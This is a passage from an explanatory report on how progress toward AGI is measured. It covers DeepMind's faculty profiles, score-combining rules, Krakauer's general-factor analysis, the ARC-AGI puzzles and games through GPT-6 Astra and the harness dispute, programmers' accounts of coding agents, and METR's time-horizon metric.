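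### Profiles and human baselines

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that existing measures, including the Hendrycks score, don't cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with people. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper doesn't count speed, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, and proposes measuring it separately.

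Under their procedure, evaluators give a system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so the answers can't leak into training data, and an independent party audits the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms.

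Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this framework and the 2023 levels, but the two use different comparison groups. A system that translates Portuguese badly might still rank at the 90th percentile of all adults, because most adults know no Portuguese, but below the 50th percentile of people who can translate it.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a system's results on ten faculties as a profile, and don't propose a total score. They interpret the profile by its weakest faculty. They consider a system below the human median on even one faculty to have significant weaknesses, and describe a system above the median on all ten as able to match at least half of the people sampled.

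Most people would not meet a standard that requires scoring above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would meet it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, about one in eleven would. A system that met this standard would therefore be more consistently able than a typical person, and a system could fail it while resembling most people in the sample.

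Burnell and colleagues illustrated the framework with three hypothetical systems and did not score any real ones, because good tests were scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework along with Google's public contest to build the missing tests.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

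Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on eight abilities and 10 on the other two, and the cut-off for some label is 70. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is

$$\frac{8\times 90+2\times 10}{10}=74$$

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(90^{8}\times 10^{2}\right)^{1/10}\approx 58$$

The minimum is 10. The same system therefore crosses the cut-off under the arithmetic mean but fails under the other two rules. Counting the abilities that score above 70, instead of averaging, also gives an ambiguous result, because eight out of ten is certainly "most" but perhaps not "a very high percentage".

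All three rules belong to one family, the power means. For $n$ positive scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness.

The Hendrycks score is an arithmetic mean. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that exceptional performance in one domain can therefore hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the full profile along with the total for this reason.

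The geometric mean has its own serious fault: it is too sensitive to very low scores. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 because each has a zero for memory storage, so the measure would show no progress between 2023 and 2025. If GPT-5 then earned just 1% of the marks available for storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 39, and readers could easily mistake that tiny improvement for a breakthrough.

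*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale that grades a system by its worst results. The scale groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction. A system reaches a given level only if its worst result in each family passes that family's cut-off.

The right way to combine ability scores depends on how the label will be used. For a company that wants letters translated, an average over text tasks would work well, even if the system can't process audio. If a company wants a system to run a six-month project, the weakest necessary ability matters most, because excellent spelling can't make up for missing memory. Neither company needs the minimum score across all ten abilities, because neither job uses them all.

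Averages also don't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two models can have the same mean when one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They suggest plotting each model's success rate against task difficulty. The first model's curve stays high and then drops, which lets a user predict where the model will fail.

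### Whether one ability underlies the scores

A single number would lose much less information if a model's abilities rose and fell together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tested whether they do by treating language models like people taking a set of mental tests. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the possible scores were missing.

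Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. If this sum, called the first component, captures nearly all the variation, one number per test-taker is a good summary. In people it typically captures 40–60%. Across 19 language models with complete scores on five benchmarks, it captured 90%. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science.

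Part of this pattern comes from release dates. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so their scores on different benchmarks rise together even when the skills are unrelated, just as children get better at both spelling and the long jump as they grow older. To correct for this, Krakauer removed a linear time trend from each benchmark, and the first component still captured 77%. He compares this with the 66% that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in an earlier study of 591 models. The tendency to do well on several tests at once is therefore real, at least for tests like these.

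The "fall" in the title comes from comparing successive periods on four of the benchmarks. The first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer links the drop to the arrival of models trained to reason at length. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it. When he instead added models one by one to a growing pool, the share stayed above 90%. Saturation may also contribute, because when every model scores close to the maximum on school arithmetic, the small differences between them are mostly noise.

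Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general pattern. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Arithmetic alone explains that average, because the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own mean. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, which with five tests forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative: competition mathematics with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

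Even a strong general factor would not establish that models have general intelligence, because it describes differences between models, not how good any of them is. If all 19 models did badly on all five tests, the same model could still score highest on every one. The benchmarks also leave out some areas entirely, such as hearing and remembering yesterday's conversation. If every model scores zero on an ability, those scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Krakauer's results therefore support using one number to summarise tests like his five, but not to represent all ten abilities on the Hendrycks list.

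The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. Krakauer mentions similar model designs, overlapping training data and companies' habit of improving their models on well-known benchmarks as possible causes. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the results achievement, in the sense of what a pupil has learned, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. Dhar and colleagues would drop the assumption of an underlying intelligence and measure only how widely and reliably a model performs.

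### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam that uses long stories partly tests reading, so a pupil who is still learning the language may fail it despite being good at mathematics. Psychologists have spent decades checking their tests on people, but these checks don't automatically apply to machines, which may succeed or fail for different reasons. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests might not be valid for machines, and recommended checking a test's validity before including it in an AGI benchmark.

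A spelling question that tests literacy in a child largely tests the input format in GPT-4. One item on the Hendrycks list asks which letter is missing from "do_r". A child who can't answer probably reads and writes poorly, but GPT-4 scored zero for this kind of task and full marks for writing. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so GPT-4 had no direct access to the letters inside a word.

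Tools can distort a result in the other direction. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes someone more intelligent. They also note that a question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but only tests searching if it can use the internet. Giving human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the question still doesn't test memory.

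Another way to check a test is to see whether its scores predict anything else. In people, general intelligence scores predict education and performance at work, which is a large part of why psychologists take them seriously. Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that models that scored higher on one often didn't score higher on the other. The puzzles may miss abilities that users value, or users may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer.

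The same check applies to the ten faculties in the DeepMind framework. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people, but they say researchers still need to demonstrate these links. Until then, a high percentile for planning is only indirect evidence that a system can manage a project. Burnell and colleagues consider it essential to test a system on the actual work before deploying it.

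## The ARC-AGI puzzles, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The scales described so far grade what a system can already do. François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns to do something new. There have been three versions since 2019, and language models did badly on each at first but later solved or nearly solved it. Progress was fastest on the third, where the best model scored 0.51% in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it by September in one of two harnesses.

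### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* expresses the idea as a formula. Without its weighting terms, a system's intelligence is the average over a set of tasks of

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}$$

A task adds nothing to the score if the system never learns it to the required standard. Generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience are all fractions of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the part that even the best solution to the practice problems would not contain. Prior knowledge is the part the system had from the start, and experience is the useful information it gained from practice.

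Two systems might master the same game, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1, but need different amounts of experience. A system that needs 0.1 of experience scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4, while one that needs 0.7 scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. They play equally well, but the first is four times as intelligent by this measure.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet therefore designed puzzles that keep the fraction's denominator small. They require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is, how to count and what symmetry looks like. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it.

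In a simple invented puzzle, the first example's input grid is black except for a blue bar of two squares and a red L of four, and only the red L remains in the output. The rule might be "keep the red shape". The second input has a single red square, a green pair and a blue block of six, and only the blue block remains. This rules out "keep the red shape" and also "remove the smallest shape", which would have left the green pair. "Keep the largest shape" fits both examples. The test grid has a blue line of three squares, a red block of four and a green T of five, so the correct answer is a grid with only the green T, and every square must be right.

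The puzzles limit experience only within each puzzle, so developers can train a system on a huge number of similar ones beforehand. The winners of the 2025 competition generated hundreds of thousands for this purpose. In 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for the second version after training from scratch, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A good score can therefore reflect plenty of specialised practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

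### o3 in December 2024

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize on 20 December 2024, reported much higher scores for OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, at about $4,500 per puzzle.

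Chollet called this a step-function increase, but he did not think o3 was AGI. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He was also preparing a second version of the puzzles, and early tests suggested that o3 would score below 30% on it even with a great deal of computing, while a clever person with no training would score above 95%. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

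ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but more complicated rules. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes a study in which two to ten people attempted each puzzle, and concludes that people can solve all of them without prior training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that spring scored about 3%, even lower than Chollet had warned.

That gap closed in about a year. When the third version appeared in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated and attributed much of the progress to the software around the models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 98.5% for Astra on the first version and 95.0% on the second. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 97.5% and 92.5%, which left little room for either test to distinguish the two models.

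### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that a player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 possible colours and a list of permitted actions at each step. Nobody tells the player which squares form an object, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The earlier versions didn't require most of this because their examples already contained all the evidence.

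Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. At least two people without special training solved each of the 135 games.

The scoring depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level of a game, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If a system completes the level in $a$ actions, its efficiency relative to people is

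$$\frac{h}{a}$$

If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that needs 80 has an efficiency of 0.5. The official metric compares each level this way and combines the results across games. A score of 100% means the system completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

Counting actions is a practical way to measure the "experience" in Chollet's formula, because each action gives the player new information about the game. A system can think for any length of time between actions without losing points. The human baseline is a median that excludes people who never completed a level, so it is stricter than the median of everyone who played.

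In spring 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs to find out why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out its purpose. In a game called cd82, the player turns a container and then dips it in paint to copy a target picture. Opus discovered that it could turn the container by its fourth action and use the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two and scored 0%.

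Models also misidentified new games as old ones such as Tetris or Frogger and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. Sometimes a model completed a level by luck. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, even though it misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking and scored 2.04% on the game.

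The two models failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and kept to it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering others and did not turn any of them into a plan.

### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. It tested each level with its standard harness and again with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. All the scores come from semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish.

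| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

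IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model can still see its past actions and some short notes. Once the conversation passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the earliest messages. The adapter keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long instead of cutting off the beginning.

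With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. At that setting there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, so a better record of the game itself probably explains much of the gain.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The hard part is working out the rules, which is consistent with the failures of Opus and GPT-5.5.

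Astra's notes suggest how it overcame that difficulty. It invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant lengthening one coloured mechanism and then shortening another. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

Astra used few actions but a lot of computation. Even if the $18,817 run covered all 135 games, it cost about $139 per game, more than ten times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid people per attempt before bonuses. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against costs because the foundation considers using resources efficiently part of intelligence, and by that standard people are still well ahead.

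### A step change, but not proof of AGI

In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, roughly double the best earlier score, 30.2% by Anthropic's Opus 5. That is a very large improvement on a test where the record had been 0.51% six months before. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later pointed out that the difference in harness made it unfair. The comparison also leaves out Opus 5.

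Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, said the model showed a step change both in solving unfamiliar games and in how efficiently it learned to solve them. The jump did not extend to a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

The foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, it had announced that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its two judgements are compatible because the test is better at ruling out AGI than at proving it. The foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as people do, so a system that can't learn games that untrained people can learn doesn't meet it. Learning all the games meets the definition only for a small set of skills, in games with fixed rules and definite endings.

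### The model or the model with its memory

In July, before Astra, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness understates its models' abilities. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding problem in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game but did so badly at simple puzzle games. After OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of cd82, the paint game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

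The human comparison supports OpenAI, since none of the 500 people forgot their plan after each move. Under the standard harness, a model is like a chess player who gets a list of the moves so far and a few notes, and has to work out the strategy again every turn. This may explain some of the failures from the spring, when ARC Prize found that models did not carry lessons from one level to the next. The adapter adds no hints about the games, and any developer can switch on the same features.

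ARC Prize makes a reasonable case for the standard harness too. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it choose what to write down. Knowing what to record is part of the ability to learn, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Using the same harness for every model also allows a fair comparison between companies, whose own memory features differ. Readers can inspect a model's notes, whereas even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves.

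Another risk is that the harness, rather than the model, solves the games. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Schema raised Sol to 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to about 99%. These scores are a little higher than they would otherwise be, because the team reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Still, if any harness is acceptable, models had nearly solved the public games by July, and Astra's score in September was not much of a breakthrough.

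Chollet's formula can separate these cases. The people who built Schema worked out a good method for learning games of this kind and gave it to the model, so the method counts as prior knowledge, at the bottom of the fraction. Preserving a model's own thoughts adds only what the model produced itself, so Astra's adapter score is the fairer one for a claim about how efficiently it learns compared with people. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and it built small software libraries for particular games. The foundation treated the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no tools.

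The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model can continue a task using only its own notes after losing its earlier reasoning. This ability matters in jobs that last for weeks and produce more material than a model can process at once.

The harness changes the ranking of models as well as their scores. Faisal reports that in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. On these figures, a customer who wants a model that takes good notes might choose Claude, but one who can use OpenAI's memory features has no reason to prefer it. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, clearly labeled.

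Much of the recent work on the games deals with memory. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's 2026 best-paper prize with a system that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done, and lets it search that record with code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files. The entry runs on a single graphics card without internet access and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. None of its training used the test games, so whatever it learned about them during a run was in its current context or its files.

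### A harder test each time

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years before o3, the second about one year, and the third six months if Astra's adapter score counts. Each time, the foundation had a harder test ready or in preparation. To a developer, this can look like moving the goalposts, because a company that solves a test with "AGI" in its name learns that the result doesn't establish AGI and that another test is coming. If this can go on forever, no result could satisfy the foundation.

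ARC Prize replies that it never said passing any single version would mean AGI had arrived. It says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and a test that everyone passes can't measure a gap. Chollet had also named a stopping point in 2024, when he said AGI would have arrived once people could no longer find tasks that were easy for them and hard for AI. The foundation kept the same criterion for the first three versions and replaced only the tasks, whereas moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success after someone has succeeded.

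This defence works, but it limits what a low score can show. The designers of each version looked for tasks that people could do and current models could not, so the first scores were bound to be poor. GPT-5.5's 0.43% showed a real gap, but not that the model had less than one per cent of a person's ability to adapt. A test built from tasks that are easy for models and impossible for people could give people equally low scores.

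The competition for independent teams shows how quickly a gap can close once researchers have a test to work on. ARC Prize's rules bar internet access during runs, so entries can't use the large commercial models. The best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24.03% in 2025. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), and three other teams passed the 85% target. ARC Prize had already decided that 2026 would be the last year for this version (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

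ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. After Astra's results, ARC Prize also said it was considering how to test for open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI systems. Most people have never invented anything of note, and nobody can redesign their own brain. If the new test requires only small inventions that untrained people can manage in an afternoon, such as an improvised tool, it will still measure the gap that Chollet described. If ordinary people fail it too, a low score will no longer be a reason to think that a system is below human level.

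## Coding agents since late 2025 and the search for a break in the trend

Between November 2025 and February 2026, many programmers found that they could hand a coding agent a whole piece of work and keep most of what it produced. They concluded from this experience, not from test scores, that AI had crossed a threshold. They were judging usefulness, which ARC Prize's games don't try to measure. Usefulness is harder to check than a score, because each programmer judges it on different work. Researchers have since looked for the same change in test results, in the pace of research at one AI company, and in the amount of software programmers produce.

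### What programmers reported

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Programmers mostly used these models through agents such as Claude Code, which reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2026 that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand with autocomplete in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents by December. A month later he added that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. He also complained that the models made wrong assumptions without checking them and sometimes wrote a thousand lines where a hundred would do.

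The programmer Simon Willison tried Opus 4.5 for a weekend before its release, and it did most of the work on a large update to one of his software libraries. When his early access ran out, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that everyday work was less useful for comparing models than he had expected. Opus may well have been better at harder jobs, but that difference wouldn't show up in work both models could do.

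*AGI is Here* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, drew a much bolder conclusion. Its author, a programmer named Gordon who has followed debates about AGI for 25 years, wrote it about two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. He asked himself what he would have expected of an AGI in 2018, before GPT-2, and listed four abilities:

- thinking, including new reasoning
- planning, including plans for actions nobody has envisaged before
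- achieving goals, including intermediate goals that the system sets for itself
- enough flexibility to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do

Gordon thought it hard to deny that the new models could think, plan and achieve goals. He was less sure about their flexibility, since they couldn't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blamed their harnesses for this more than the models themselves. He called the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning an AI just general enough to deserve the label, even if it can't keep learning, perceive everything a person can or control a body.

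Gordon's list has no cut-off for how good a model must be. He accepted that he could perhaps have made the same declaration about Opus 4 or GPT-5 in 2025, and said only that those models were worse on all four counts. He made it when he did because he could now delegate more work than he would expect of a junior engineer.

Several readers objected that Gordon was judging the models in the field that suited them best. One wrote that their competence dropped sharply outside coding. Another had once thought the older Opus 4 had a general ability to plan and monitor its own thinking, until it became confused by tasks only slightly outside its usual territory. He expected Opus 4.6 to have the same trouble outside code and mathematics. One reader also complained that the post gave no examples. Gordon conceded that he was not attempting a rigorous argument and said he had written the post because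 the state of things alarmed him.

Gordon had also taken the friendly reception as a sign that most readers agreed. A reader who completely disagreed replied that he had not planned to comment because he did not want to debate the matter. The same bias affects all such testimony, since a programmer who notices a dramatic change is more likely to write about it than one who notices nothing.

Programmers can also misjudge their own speed. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI than without it, but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought the new data understated the benefit, because the developers who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away.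 It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. After talking to participants, METR judged that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The refusals are good evidence that developers had come to value the tools, but not of how much faster they worked.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a later pilot, avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a script for training a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The gain is large for two models released in the same year, but it comes from one task with a clear measure of success.

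### Fifty steps in a row

In the ten-step job described earlier, an ordinary improvement per step looked like a new ability to anyone who counted only finished jobs. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. Suppose a task needs 50 steps in a row and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$. Suppose also that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely, and that the agent can't repair them. The probability that it completes the task is then

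$$p^{50}$$

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 95% |

If developers cut an agent's error rate by the same proportion every year, the trend has no break. But a programmer who tries the agent on 50-step tasks will see it fail nearly every time for a long while, then start to succeed more often than not within a fairly short period. Steady progress through this range would therefore give a user Karpathy's impression that agents did not work before December and worked afterwards, though a real jump would have given the same impression.

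Neither assumption holds exactly. A coding agent can run a program's tests, notice a mistake and fix it. If it gets 90% of steps right at first and repairs nine of every ten mistakes, 99% of its steps end up right. Its chance of finishing a 50-step task then rises from 0.5% to 61%, with no improvement in its first attempts. Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get every later step wrong, and in that case a long task is not much riskier than a short one.

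The example fits what researchers saw in early agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for a single step.

### The dispute about emergent abilities

AI researchers had already argued about similar arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit sums, and accuracy rose abruptly in larger versions.

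Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. The arithmetic test gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^4$. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 6% to 66%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored the GPT-3 models' sums by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on the BIG-bench test collection appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

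Later work suggests that some abilities do start at a particular point, although others only look sudden because of how researchers score them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

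Partial credit is better for predicting how the next model will perform, but it can overstate how useful the current one is, because some tasks fail if any part is wrong. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not reach the intended account.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the length of tasks that agents can complete. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not a measure of how long an agent runs.

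METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, one task that takes people about eight hours is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing special code for graphics chips, without losing any of the program's functions. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. An agent then tries each task six times.

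METR fits a curve to the agent's results. With $t$ as the human time for a task, the curve has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the probability of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that probability is 50%), and $k$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

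METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. If an agent had a constant risk of a fatal error per hour of human work, as in the 50-step example, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or almost four hours. The gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Because of this variation, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and an agent reaches 80% only on quite short tasks.

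A slowly falling curve also makes the 50% horizon very sensitive to small changes in success rate. The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a $k$ of about 0.6. At that value, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the horizon. A headline such as "time horizon doubles in three months" can therefore describe a fairly modest improvement in success rate.

Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review. A programmer who can tell in ten minutes whether the agent has done a day's work correctly may be happy with a 50% success rate, because a failure wastes only ten minutes. Someone who would need half a day to find a hidden error may not want the agent even at 80%.

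The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly, from tasks that take people about two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5. The estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the estimates in January, gives a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. In a year, these rates multiply the task length by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The shorter doubling times for recent models suggest an acceleration, but part of the change comes from the tasks used, because METR's older collection gives 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023.

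Estimates for the strongest models are based on little evidence. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

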